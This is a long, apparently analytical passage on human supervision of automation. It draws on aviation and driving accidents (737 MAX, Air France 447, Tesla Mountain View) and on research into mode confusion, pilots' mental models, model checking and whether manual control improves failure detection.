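The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft faced a control function that their manuals did not explain. Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the new model handle more like older 737s at high nose angles. MCAS relied on a single sensor to detect when the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the sensor showed this while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser to lower the nose. False readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

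An accurate mental model of older 737s could mislead a pilot flying the MAX. In the older aircraft, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from driving the nose down. Boeing designed MCAS on the MAX to keep working when the pilot pulled back, because it could not have served its purpose otherwise. No manual explained this difference to pilots.

Indonesia's investigators named nine contributing factors in their 2019 report on the Lion Air crash. These included missing information about MCAS, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, reliance on a single sensor, faulty maintenance of that sensor, and poor coordination between the pilots. The captain had countered MCAS more than twenty times with the trim switches on his control column before handing over to the first officer, who countered it less effectively.

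The day before the crash, another Lion Air crew met the same fault in the same aircraft. They knew nothing about MCAS either, but they saw the stabiliser moving when it should not, used the switches that cut off its electric motor, and landed safely in Jakarta. General knowledge of the 737 was enough to stop a malfunction whose cause they could not have known. They also had a third pilot in the cockpit, who was free to watch and suggested using the switches, so knowledge may not have been the only difference between the crews.

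The Ethiopian crew had more information because, after the first crash, Boeing and the FAA had reminded pilots of the existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. The crew of flight 302 used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. Their French and American counterparts objected that the report included too little about the crew's actions, including their control of speed and thrust. If that objection is right, missing information explains the second crash less completely than the first.

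### Air France 447, 2009

The Air France 447 accident fits less easily with the idea that supervisors mainly lack an understanding of their automation, because the autopilot was no longer flying the aircraft when things went wrong. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic with 228 people on board, and the captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings began to disagree, and the autopilot disconnected, as designed.

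The pilots only had to keep the nose angle and thrust close to their normal values until the readings recovered. Instead, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. It stalled, meaning the wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. To recover, the copilot had to lower the nose, but he held it up most of the time. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the first false readings.

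*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigator, the BEA, describes gaps in the copilots' flying skill and knowledge. Neither had practised flying by hand near a stall at high altitude. They also seemed not to have fully absorbed the theory of flight near an aircraft's maximum altitude, although the airline's manual devoted 38 pages to it. According to the BEA, understanding the physics could have helped them considerably to anticipate what would happen and start a descent in time. These gaps were in domain competence, the kind of skill that Bainbridge expected to fade in people who mostly monitor.

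The automation still contributed to the confusion after it had handed over control. When the speed readings failed, the flight controls switched automatically to alternate law, a mode without stall protection. The other copilot read out the change, but the BEA thought the pilot flying may not have realised what it implied. If he shared the common belief that this aircraft could not stall, the stall warning would have made no sense to him. The flight director also reappeared just before the warning and indicated a climb, and the BEA thought he probably followed it.

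The stall warning was confusing. By design, the system rejected the measured angle of the airflow when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning could stop while the aircraft was deep in a stall and start again when the speed picked up. No instrument showed the angle directly. The pilot also seems to have feared that he was flying too fast. Fifty-one seconds after the warning began, he said he had the impression of too much speed, and he pulled the thrust back to idle.

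The BEA presents much of this as only possible, since no recording can show what a pilot believed. The evidence for weak handling is firmer, because the flight recorder captured every movement of the controls. A better understanding of alternate law and the flight director might have made the crew more likely to believe the stall warning, but it would not have taught them to fly at 38,000 feet without a reliable speed reading. The BEA recommended compulsory practice in manual flying near the stall.

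### Mountain View, 2018

A driver in California knew where his car's automation might fail, and it failed there while he was probably playing a game on his phone. He was commuting in a Tesla Model X on 23 March 2018 with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot controls speed and steering but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. At a junction in Mountain View, it steered left out of its lane into the paved triangle between the highway and an exit. The car then accelerated towards its set speed and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver.

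The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) supports the story that the driver had complained about this place. Family members and a friend said that Autopilot had steered towards the triangle many times. Four days before the crash, he wrote to the friend that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The service centre recorded a different complaint, about the navigation system and cruise control.

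Data from the car support his message. The NTSB examined the logs of fifteen morning commutes and found two similar events, on 27 February and 19 March. The logs had no location data, but the investigators judged from his usual route that both happened near the same spot. Each time, Autopilot steered left and the driver, whose hands were on the wheel, steered back within two seconds.

On the day of the crash, the driver had almost six seconds between the car's first movement to the left and the impact, but he neither steered nor braked. A game was open on his phone, which was sending and receiving data at a rate consistent with online play. Earlier logs show the game active during his drive to work on the four previous mornings, with Autopilot engaged. The investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone. They attributed his failure to react to distraction, probably by the game,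 and to overreliance on Autopilot. They blamed the steering error on Autopilot's limitations and found that the car's poor monitoring of the driver allowed his inattention to continue. In the last fifteen minutes, he took his hands off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds, but the car gave him no warning to put them back.

The driver had the most practical kind of system-specific understanding, since he could name a place where the system failed. He also watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time and belonged to an owners' group. The NTSB ruled out his familiarity with the car and the road as a factor in the crash. In principle, his knowledge should have reduced the attention he needed, because he could have put the phone down before that junction and picked it up afterwards. But he could know that the system sometimes failed there without expecting it to fail on a given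 day, and perhaps he could not tell on which days it would. He drove past several times a week, and the NTSB found no such event on most of the mornings it examined.

### What accident records leave out

Nobody would have looked for the two successful corrections at Mountain View if the driver had not later died. Successful supervision normally leaves no report. The supervisor notices a problem, corrects it and carries on, and may soon forget it. Accident records therefore cannot show how often supervisors fail, because they leave out the times supervisors faced the same problem and dealt with it.

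Accidents alone cannot show how dangerous a particular gap in knowledge is. A gap as common as the one about the aborted takeoff will turn up in most crews that crash, whether or not it contributed. To find out whether it raises the risk, investigators would have to compare crews that crashed with crews that faced the same situation without crashing.

The BEA came close to such a comparison when it examined reports and statements from other crews about seventeen events in conditions similar to those of Air France 447. These crews also found the situation hard to analyse and rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what else they could see. Yet they survived, so confusion alone was not enough to cause a crash. Some of them had controlled the nose angle and thrust first, but the BEA does not say how many, so the comparison cannot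 establish that this is why they survived.

Mode errors are also common on flights that end safely. Rosenkrans cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of changes on the mode display. He also reprints a report from a Boeing 737 captain whose autopilot changed its steering mode in the turbulent wake of another aircraft. Neither pilot noticed, and they strayed about 70 degrees off course before a controller corrected them. The mistake might have caused a collision if another aircraft had been in their path.

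Simulator experiments can supply the missing failure rates because the researchers know how many pilots faced each problem. In a 1995 experiment, also cited by Rosenkrans, the researchers caused uncommanded changes of vertical mode. The display showed each change normally, but 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path. That rate applies only to the conditions the researchers chose.

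Looking only at accidents also distorts the comparison between flying skill and understanding of the automation. When the automation surprises a pilot, good flying may still prevent an accident, and the event is then recorded as an incident or not at all. The surprises that become accidents are mostly those from which the crew did not recover, so accident crews will tend to look weak at both flying and understanding the automation.

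### The six cases compared

None of the investigators sorted their findings under the four headings used here, and other readers might place some of them differently.

| Accident | Domain competence | System-specific understanding | Attention | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, 1992 | No clear gap | Uncertain; both pilots were new to the aircraft | Missing: neither pilot caught the wrong mode or the steep descent | The display made two very different settings look alike |
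| Nagoya, 1994 | Possible gap: the crew did not correct the trim | Missing: how to leave go-around mode and what the autopilot did when the pilot resisted it | Partly missing: the crew noticed the mode but not the moving stabiliser | No clear warning that the stabiliser was moving |
| Asiana 214, 2013 | Partly missing: hand flying and visual approaches | Missing: when the autothrottle stops controlling speed | Missing: the crew did not monitor airspeed adequately | Inadequate manuals and training |
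| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Disputed, especially in the second crash | Missing, because the manuals did not explain MCAS | Not the main problem | Missing before the first crash, and incomplete before the second |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Missing: high-altitude handling and recognising a stall | Probably incomplete: alternate law and the flight director | The crew never mentioned the stall warning | No direct display of the airflow angle, and an intermittent warning |
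| Mountain View, 2018 | No clear gap | Largely present | Missing: probably distracted by a game | No alert when the car left its lane |

The cases support a limited version of the claim that supervisors need to understand their particular system. At Nagoya and San Francisco, qualified pilots took actions that made sense to them as pilots, and the automation responded in ways they did not expect. The 737 MAX crews were in a similar position through no fault of their own. Investigators could trace these misunderstandings step by step to the loss of the aircraft, which is better evidence of cause than a gap in the crew's knowledge alone.

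The other three accidents show why understanding the system is not enough. At Strasbourg, an ordinary check of the rate of descent could have exposed the error. The Mountain View driver needed to watch the road. After the autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected, the crew mainly needed to fly the plane. Understanding the system seems to matter most while the automation is still acting, and skill at the task itself when the supervisor has to take over. These six accidents were chosen because they are famous, so they can suggest this division but cannot show which kind of failure is more common.

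## Why do wrong mental models survive years of use?

Using a machine corrects a person's mental model of it only if the model leads them to a wrong prediction, they notice the error, and they can work out which part of the model to change. In an automated cockpit, at least one of these conditions is often missing. A pilot who misunderstood the landing gear lever would find out on the next flight, but misunderstandings of the autopilot can last for years, which is why pilots with more flight hours were no better at explaining its surprising behavior than pilots with fewer.

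### Weak feedback

Javaux (1998) uses several examples in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* to show that the Boeing 737's mode display gives pilots poor evidence for checking their ideas about the aircraft's modes. Pilots select the level change mode with a switch called LVL CHG, but the display never shows those letters. During a climb, it shows "N1" for thrust and "MCP SPD" for speed, and the pilot has to infer the mode from these two labels.

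Another indication is misleading. When the flight management system is steering a climb and the aircraft reaches a lower altitude that the pilot has set on the panel, it levels off and the display changes to "ALT HOLD". A pilot would conclude that the autopilot has switched to its altitude hold mode, but the vertical navigation mode is still in control, and the only clue is the thrust label beside it. The aircraft flies level either way, so nothing happens to correct the mistake.

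In *Autopilot Tutor*, Sherry, Feary and colleagues modelled another autopilot's behaviour from its software and found a similar ambiguity. The display shows the same pair of labels whether the aircraft will climb to the assigned altitude and level off or is flying away from that altitude and will not level off.

Sometimes the feedback is so weak that even perfect understanding would not be enough. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) analyses an incident from Degani's own driving. In slow traffic on a rainy night, he set his car's cruise control to 40 mph. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at about 60 mph for some ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. On the exit ramp, he took his foot off the pedal to slow down for a bend. When the car dropped just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control as the car sped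 into an empty intersection.

Andre and Degani describe five states of the cruise control and compare what the driver can see in each. The controls look the same when the driver has switched the system on without setting a speed as they do when he is overriding a set speed with the accelerator. When he releases the accelerator, the car keeps slowing down in the first state but slows only to the set speed in the second. Even a driver who knew all five states and every rule for moving between them couldn't predict which would happen unless he remembered what he had pressed earlier. A display that hides the machine's state therefore also hides the evidence that would correct a user's mistaken idea of the rules.

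### Situations that never test the model

A wrong model can also give the right answer every time a pilot uses it. Javaux suggests this happened in the 737-300 study, where most pilots gave a procedure for aborting a takeoff that works only at higher speeds. In the simulator, pilots usually practise aborting at high speed, close to the last moment at which the aircraft can still stop on the runway, because those aborts are the most dangerous. The procedure works at that speed, so this practice doesn't reveal that it fails at low speed.

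### Workarounds

Pilots also avoid the parts of the automation they find hard to understand. Sherry and colleagues report that many airlines had restricted functions they considered too complex, or taught pilots only a limited use of them, to avoid the cost of training. Pilots also chose not to use some functions. Sarter and Woods see the same habit in many kinds of skilled work, where people adapt new technology to the immediate task, often in ways its designers did not intend.

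Avoiding a confusing function is sensible on any single flight, when a familiar method will work and the confusing one might not. Over a career, though, a pilot who avoids the function has little reason to learn it and few chances to discover a mistake about how it works. The pilot may then encounter it for the first time when a controller's instruction or a failure rules out the familiar method.

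### Facts that pilots can recite but not use

Some pilots in the 737-300 study knew how the autothrottle behaves but did not use that knowledge. Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge, which a person can state, from procedural knowledge, which guides what the person does. Reading a manual produces mainly declarative knowledge. According to the theory of learning that Sherry and colleagues use, procedural knowledge comes from solving many problems and getting immediate feedback on each answer.

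Sherry and colleagues built a computer tutor on this principle. In one exercise, the aircraft is level at 5,000 feet and a controller clears it to 6,000. The pilot has to choose the right action on the panel, then say what the mode display will show and what the autopilot's goal will be. The tutor corrects mistakes at once. At first it also labels each control with the effect it would have at that moment, then gradually removes the labels. The exercises make pilots predict what the automation will do, which ordinary flights rarely require. Sherry and colleagues planned to test the tutor against existing manuals but reported no results, so its value depends on how well the general theory applies to pilots.

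### How experience simplifies a model

Experience can fail to correct a wrong mental model. Javaux, a psychologist at the University of Liège, argues that it can also make a correct one worse.

He began by writing down the rules by which the 737's autopilot changes mode. This was harder than he expected, because the airline's operations manual was sometimes incomplete, inconsistent or wrong. He had to consult the maintenance manual, question instructors and try things out in a simulator. He found 44 rules for just four modes, and estimated that the whole aircraft might have one or two hundred, which a pilot has to remember somehow.

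Javaux argues that a pilot's memory of a rule depends on how often the rule operates and how often each of its conditions is true when the pilot uses it. Pilots remember a rule only weakly if it rarely operates. They also forget a condition that is nearly always true, even if they use the rule every day.

The rule for engaging altitude hold shows how this works. The full version is:

*If the aircraft is not following the glideslope, and the pilot presses the altitude hold button, altitude hold engages.*

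Pilots use this several times on a normal flight, nearly always when the aircraft is not on the glideslope. They could ignore the first condition on almost every occasion and still be right. After enough flights, what remains is:

*If the pilot presses the altitude hold button, altitude hold engages.*

The shorter rule is easier to remember and works until a controller asks an aircraft on its final approach to stop descending. Javaux reports that a pilot in this situation can be seen pressing the button repeatedly with no effect.

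Both kinds of forgetting affect the rule for levelling off after an abandoned landing. The autopilot climbs and should then capture the altitude the pilot has selected, but it does so only if that altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the climb began and the horizontal stabiliser is in a suitable position. Pilots seldom abandon landings, so their memory of the whole rule is weak. When they do, both conditions are usually true, so pilots forget these details first. A pilot who has forgotten them may not check that the capture has begun, and the aircraft may climb through the selected altitude.

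Javaux adds a second process, in which people notice a pattern and extend it too far. Several other climbing modes switch to capture automatically as the aircraft nears its selected altitude. A pilot who has learned this will tend to assume that the mode for abandoning a landing does the same, without extra conditions. Forgetting the two conditions produces the same wrong rule, so neither process corrects the other.

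This account can explain why pilots' flight hours were such a poor guide to their understanding. Extra flying strengthens the common rules but not the exceptions, which are what the researchers asked about. The account fits one result of the 737-300 study less well. Experienced pilots were better than newcomers at predicting a rare event, the mode change that follows too steep a climb. Perhaps some of them had seen it during a thousand hours of flying.

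Javaux calls his results preliminary. He estimated the frequencies by interviewing instructors, some of whom rarely flew in airline service. He says his account explains most if not all of the difficulties already known, but it is easier to explain known errors than to predict new ones. In several cases he predicted an error that nobody had reported to him, and the airline's instructors confirmed it. But they were not independent judges, because instructors had also supplied the frequencies. A better test would record how often each condition is true on real flights, predict from this which conditions pilots will forget, and only then question the pilots.

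Javaux had earlier tried a measure that counts how many conditions a pilot has to check, on average, to decide whether a rule applies. For a rule with three conditions, the pilot always checks the first, checks the second only if the first is true, and checks the third only if the first two are true. If each condition is as likely to be true as false, the average is 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 checks. Javaux found that this measure could not predict which mistakes pilots make. That supports the idea that frequency matters, because the measure treats every condition alike, whereas pilots seem to forget the ones that hardly ever matter.

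### When is a model good enough?

A good mental model of an autopilot leaves out most of the detail. To say that a pilot's model is wrong, a researcher needs a way to separate harmless omissions from dangerous ones. Degani later developed a method for this with Michael Heymann.

In their method, the analyst draws the machine as a state diagram, in which each mode is a state and each event, such as pressing a button or reaching an altitude, moves the machine from one mode to another. The analyst then draws a second diagram of the user's model, which can come from the manual or from interviews. Starting both diagrams in the same mode, the analyst applies the same events to each and looks for a point where the user predicts one mode and the machine enters another.

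Let *M*(*m*, *e*) be the mode the machine enters from mode *m* when event *e* happens, and let *U*(*u*, *e*) be the mode the user predicts from mode *u*. Each event changes the pair (*m*, *u*) into (*M*(*m*, *e*), *U*(*u*, *e*)). The user's model is good enough for a task if no possible sequence of events makes *m* and *u* differ in a way that matters for the task.

The user can treat several modes as one if the task never requires telling them apart. This condition must hold for every possible sequence of events, however rare. Learning by experience differs mainly in that it tests common sequences thousands of times and some rare ones never.

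### An altitude change at the wrong moment

A simplified autopilot with three modes illustrates the method. In vertical speed mode, it climbs or descends at a fixed rate and checks whether it is nearing the selected altitude. In altitude capture, it gradually levels off. In altitude hold, it stays level. The example uses a rule that Javaux records for the 737: if the pilot changes the selected altitude by more than 100 feet during capture, the autopilot returns to vertical speed mode. The pilot in the example doesn't know this rule and thinks the autopilot stays in capture and aims for the new altitude.

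| Mode now | Event | Machine's next mode | Pilot's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed | Pilot selects a new altitude | Vertical speed | Vertical speed |
| Vertical speed | Aircraft nears the selected altitude | Altitude capture | Altitude capture |
| Altitude capture | Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | Altitude hold | Altitude hold |
| Altitude capture | Pilot selects a new altitude | **Vertical speed** | **Altitude capture** |
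| Altitude hold | Pilot selects a new altitude | Altitude hold | Altitude hold |

Suppose the aircraft is climbing to 8,000 feet in vertical speed mode, which matches the pilot's mental model. At 7,500 feet the autopilot enters altitude capture, as the pilot expects. At 7,600 feet a controller tells the crew to return to 7,000, and the pilot turns the altitude knob, expecting the aircraft to stop climbing and settle at 7,000 feet. Instead, the autopilot goes back to vertical speed mode and keeps the rate of climb it had at that moment. Since 7,000 feet is already below the aircraft, there is no selected altitude ahead to capture, so the aircraft climbs through 8,000 feet without leveling off.

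If the controller had changed the altitude to 9,000 feet, the pilot's prediction of the mode would have been just as wrong. But the aircraft would have kept climbing, captured 9,000 feet and levelled off, and the pilot would have seen nothing odd except a brief change on the display. A pilot could make many such changes without discovering the mistake. The mistake matters only when capture has already begun and the aircraft has passed the new altitude.

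About half the pilots in the questionnaire study could explain a similar event. But Mauro and colleagues attributed that event to an autopilot that ignores new inputs during capture, whereas the autopilot Javaux describes changes mode in response to them. Pilots who move between aircraft types may therefore need different explanations for the same unwanted climb.

The pilot's model needs one more fact to be correct, that selecting a new altitude during capture puts the autopilot back in vertical speed mode. Adding it changes one prediction in the table and makes the two diagrams agree after every sequence of events. The pilot already knows that vertical speed mode keeps a fixed rate of climb, and can work out that the aircraft needs a separate command to descend. To use the new fact, the pilot must also know whether capture has begun, so the display has to show this clearly.

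However, Javaux expects experienced pilots to forget this sort of fact, because ignoring it usually does no harm. If the autopilot were redesigned to stay in capture mode and aim for the new altitude, the pilot's original prediction would be correct and there would be nothing extra to remember. The engineers would then have to decide what capture mode should do when the new altitude is thousands of feet away, and check that their solution did not create another surprise.

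### "Oops, it didn't arm"

NASA researcher Everett Palmer recorded a very similar surprise in a study of 22 airline crews flying two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby (2002) describes the incident in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

The crew was climbing from 2,100 feet and had clearance to 5,000. The captain set the new altitude, which armed the capture, meaning that the autopilot would level off there. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed a button to make the aircraft climb at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot began to capture 5,000 feet. A tenth of a second after that, he turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute, which took the autopilot out of capture and back into vertical speed mode. The capture had disarmed when it began, so nothing now limited the climb. The aircraft passed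 5,000 feet, and the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He stopped the climb at about 5,500 feet as a voice warning sounded.

This captain canceled the capture by changing the rate of climb, rather than the altitude as the pilot does in the worked example. He was missing almost the same fact as that pilot, that selecting another climb mode once capture has begun removes the limit. But he could not have read the display and changed his mind in a tenth of a second, so knowing the rule would have helped only if it had taught him to leave the wheel alone whenever the aircraft was close to its target.

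His remark also shows how a pilot can learn the wrong lesson from a surprise he notices. The capture had armed correctly, but his own action later cancelled it. If he still believed it had not armed, he might check the arming more carefully next time and then cancel the capture again with the same action.

### Rushby's automatic search

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used this event to show that a computer can search for such mismatches. His model of the machine tracks which vertical mode is active and whether capture is armed. The pilot's model tracks only whether the climb has a limit. In the pilot's model, a limit stays in force until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The two models agree if the pilot believes there is a limit exactly when the machine either has capture armed or is in capture mode.

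A program called Murφ then tried every possible order of four pilot actions and two stages of the climb. In 0.24 seconds on a 1990s computer, it found that the agreement broke, as it had in Palmer's simulator, when the pilot armed the capture, the aircraft neared the altitude, and the pilot then selected vertical speed mode.

Palmer and the computer scientist Nancy Leveson had analysed the autopilot by hand and proposed a change. Rushby applied their change and reran the search, then dealt with each further mismatch in turn.

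| Version of the autopilot | Mismatch that the search found |
|---|---|
| Original: capture disarms as soon as it begins | Selecting vertical speed mode during capture removes the limit, but the pilot thinks it remains |
| Capture stays armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold | Pressing altitude hold on the way up removes the limit, but the pilot thinks it remains |
| Pressing altitude hold no longer disarms capture | Pressing the arming button again during capture makes the pilot think the limit has gone, but the aircraft still levels off |
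| The arming button has no effect during capture | None |

The search of the last version covered all seven states the combined model could reach. Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether there is a limit. The search found no surprises after the pilot's actions as long as a light showed whether capture was armed and the pilot looked at it before acting. Real pilots check less reliably, as recordings of where they looked showed in the 747-400 study.

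Rushby knew about Palmer's event before he wrote his model, so finding it again shows only that the method works on a known case. The mismatch caused by the first repair is better evidence, because Leveson and Palmer's version also had it and they had not reported it, although they had warned that their change might have unwanted effects. Rushby does not claim that his model matches the real MD-88 autopilot, so these results do not show what a pilot would encounter in that aircraft.

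An analyst could also use this method to compare an operating manual with the machine it describes, or a correct model of one aircraft with a second aircraft to find what pilots must relearn when they switch. If even the simplest adequate model has too many states for a person to remember, the machine may be too complex to supervise reliably. The method requires a list of modes and rules, which an autopilot has but an AI system may not.

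### Does "loss of mode awareness" explain anything?

An investigator who says that a crew flew past its intended altitude because it lost mode awareness may only be describing the same event again. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made this kind of objection in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). Their main example was complacency, but they also criticised related terms such as situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on around one. They argued that such terms replace one broad label with another instead of breaking it down into things that researchers can measure. They also said that nobody can prove these explanations wrong. The mode awareness explanation has this problem if the only evidence for it is that the crew did something unsuitable for the mode.

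Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that researchers can measure these states separately from performance, using people's behaviour, physical responses and answers to questions. Awareness is not just another name for performance, because somebody may understand a situation and still choose the wrong action, or misunderstand it and still avoid a bad outcome.

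The 737-300 study supports this reply because its researchers could test what pilots expected of the mode display without anything going wrong in flight. But no one questions a crew in the seconds before an accident, and Dekker and Hollnagel's objection still applies when an investigator infers the crew's awareness from the crash itself.

The label also refers only to the person's contribution, but *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, points out that a mode error depends on the machine's design too.

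State diagrams avoid much of this difficulty because they replace the label with a specific prediction. In the altitude example, the prediction is that a pilot who expects capture to continue will be surprised after selecting an altitude behind the aircraft, but not after selecting one ahead. The analyst can make this prediction before any accident, and others can test it by asking pilots what they expect and putting them in both situations in a simulator. If pilots with the wrong model were no more surprised than those with the right one, the explanation would have failed.

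This solves the problem only partly, because the analyst has to suppose what the pilot believes. Rushby accepts that a person's mental model can't be read directly, so he uses one that seems plausible. His search therefore shows where the design could surprise somebody, but not how many pilots hold that model or what Palmer's captain was thinking. It also reveals little about a pilot who knows the rule but is too busy to recall it. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined this kind of search with simulations of pilots and automation acting over time.

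An analyst who chose the pilot's model after an accident, to fit what the crew did, would be using the same circular reasoning as before. Rushby suggests avoiding this with Javaux's account. The analyst would start from the model that pilots learn in training, remove the conditions that experience should make them forget, and run the simplified model against the machine. The analyst would then predict which surprises experienced pilots are likely to meet, using only the training material and a record of how often each condition is true in service.

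## Does being able to do the task make someone a better supervisor?

Everyone in the cockpit studies could fly, so those studies could not measure what flying skill adds to supervision. That requires comparing people who have done a task with people who have only watched a machine do it. Psychologists have made this comparison in the laboratory. The US armed forces made a rougher version when some services assigned drones to qualified pilots and others to people who had never flown.

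### Three days with a joystick

The best evidence that practice at a task helps people supervise it comes from Kessel and Wickens (1982), *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*. Eighteen people either controlled a moving display or monitored it. Those who controlled it noticed changes in its behaviour faster and more accurately. They kept some of this advantage when they later monitored it, but practice at monitoring did not help people who later controlled it.

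Kessel and Wickens describe what appears to be the same experiment in more detail in *The Internal Model*. Male students watched a target follow a partly predictable path across a screen. In the manual condition, they used a joystick to keep a cursor on the target while random disturbances pushed the cursor away. In the automatic condition, a simulated autopilot moved the cursor and they only watched.

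About five times in each 150-second trial, the computer changed how the cursor responded. Normally, the controls set a mixture of the cursor's speed and acceleration. After the change, they set almost only its acceleration (the weight on acceleration rose from 0.3 to 0.9). This made the cursor slow to start and hard to stop, so the person or autopilot steering it had to act well in advance. The computer made the change only when the cursor was close to the target, so that no sudden jump would reveal it. Participants pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. If they had not noticed within six seconds, the cursor gradually returned to normal.

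The students formed three groups of six. Each group spent three days in one condition, then three more in either the same condition or the other one. The first day of each three-day period was for training.

| First three days | Next three days | Result in the second period |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Monitoring | Detected changes better than people monitoring for the first time |
| Monitoring | Controlling | Did better than new controllers on the first test day, but not on the second |
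| Monitoring | Monitoring | No reliable improvement |

Kessel and Wickens scored each group by multiplying its accuracy by ten and subtracting its average response time in seconds. Accuracy ran from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection, so guessing after five seconds would score 0 and instant, perfect detection would score 10. They admit that this weighting is somewhat arbitrary, but in the first period the controllers were both faster and more accurate.

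The result is convincing because the students who only monitored had just as long to get used to the equipment. Three days of controlling reliably made students better at monitoring, but three days of monitoring did not.

### Why controlling might help

Wickens and Kessel (1977) had already pointed out in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* that a controller knows which command he has just given and can compare the response with it, while a monitor sees the cursor move but can't easily tell whether the autopilot or an outside disturbance moved it. Kessel and Wickens add that a controller who suspects a change can test for it by moving the stick. And because he adapts to the change, he can feel his own hand working differently, sometimes before the error on the screen has grown.

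A monitor cannot use these cues, since his hand is idle. Kessel and Wickens therefore conclude that the students who had been controllers brought to monitoring a better mental model of how the cursor should respond. They also found that monitors with manual experience relied on different cues from those without it.

It is less certain whether feeling the joystick helps controllers detect changes. Gawron (2019) reports in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of failure-detection research for the MITRE Corporation, that Kessel and Wickens tested this by removing the joystick's resistance. They expected controllers to get worse, but the controllers did not. Perhaps moving the hand was enough without resistance, or perhaps knowing what they had commanded mattered more than feeling it.

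A tracking task differs from most supervisory work. The students were waiting for a change that came about every half minute, while an airline pilot may wait years for a particular failure. Only one thing could go wrong, and the students had practised recognising it. Many tasks that machines now do, such as planning a route, involve no continuous movement for a person to get a feel for.

In Kessel and Wickens's experiment, the computer changed how the cursor responded but did not change the autopilot. This is like an aircraft handling differently because ice has formed on its wings. In most automation surprises, the aircraft handles normally and the autopilot does something the pilot did not expect. Controlling the cursor taught the students how it behaves, which is domain competence. Kessel and Wickens did not test whether this practice also taught them what the autopilot would do next.

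### When flying by hand gets in the way

Other experiments found that people detect failures better when a machine has control. Gawron describes one by Ephrath and Curry (1977), in which fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no outside view. The pilots flew everything by hand, left everything to the autopilot, or controlled only the sideways or only the vertical movement. They were slower to notice failures in a direction they controlled by hand. They also missed some of these failures, but never missed one in a direction the autopilot controlled.

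Wickens and Kessel say that Ephrath attributed the result to the extra work of flying by hand. Gawron reports instead that workload rose as the autopilot did more, which would rule that explanation out, so it is unclear how much workload mattered. The failures in Ephrath's study were also different. They pushed the aircraft off its path without changing how it handled, and a pilot can see that deviation on the instruments without touching the controls.

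William Rouse, whom Gawron quotes, suggested in 1981 that controlling helps when it provides cues that reveal the failure and leaves the person enough spare attention to use them, and that otherwise it only adds work. This fits both results, although Rouse offered it as a conjecture to explain already completed experiments.

The disagreement is mainly about whether it helps to be in control at the moment of failure, and a supervisor is usually not in control. The more relevant question is whether having controlled the system in the past helps someone who now only watches. Ephrath and Curry's results do not contradict Kessel and Wickens on this question, because all of Ephrath and Curry's pilots had years of practice flying by hand, which may partly explain why they did so well when watching the autopilot.

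Gawron also summarises a study by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people looked after a simulated engine while doing two other tasks. Those who managed the engine themselves detected 70% of its malfunctions, while those who monitored an automatic system detected less than 40%. Pilots detected less than 60%. The pilots were probably monitoring the automatic system. If so, their background may have helped them, but they still detected fewer malfunctions than the people who managed the engine themselves.

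Automation can also add a new task. In 1986, K. L. Kessel ran four experiments with a simple collision-avoidance game and concluded that automation made players worse because they had to predict its actions and adapt to them. Players improved when the automation adapted to them instead.

### Who may fly a drone?

By 2000 the US armed services had different rules about who could operate a drone. Weeks (2000), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operator Qualifications*, found that the Air Force reserved the Predator for officers who were already pilots, or navigators with a commercial pilot's licence and a qualification to fly on instruments. The Navy, the Marine Corps and the Army trained enlisted personnel to fly the smaller Pioneer and Hunter, and did not require previous flying experience.

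The services did not choose their rules as an experiment, so any difference between the two groups' accident records could come from the aircraft, the missions, the airspace or the operators' ranks and training, as well as from their flying experience. The FAA treats drones as aircraft, so their operators must be qualified for the airspace they use. The Predator flew high and far from its operators, in airspace where the rules required a pilot with an instrument qualification. The Pioneer and Hunter flew lower and closer to their operators, in restricted airspace.

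Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) describes an Air Force study in which experienced military pilots made as many errors of judgement as enlisted operators who had never flown. This suggests that flying experience does not prevent bad decisions, but the error counts mean little without knowing how many hours each group spent operating drones and how hard those missions were. If the pilots had the harder missions, an equal number of errors could even reflect greater skill.

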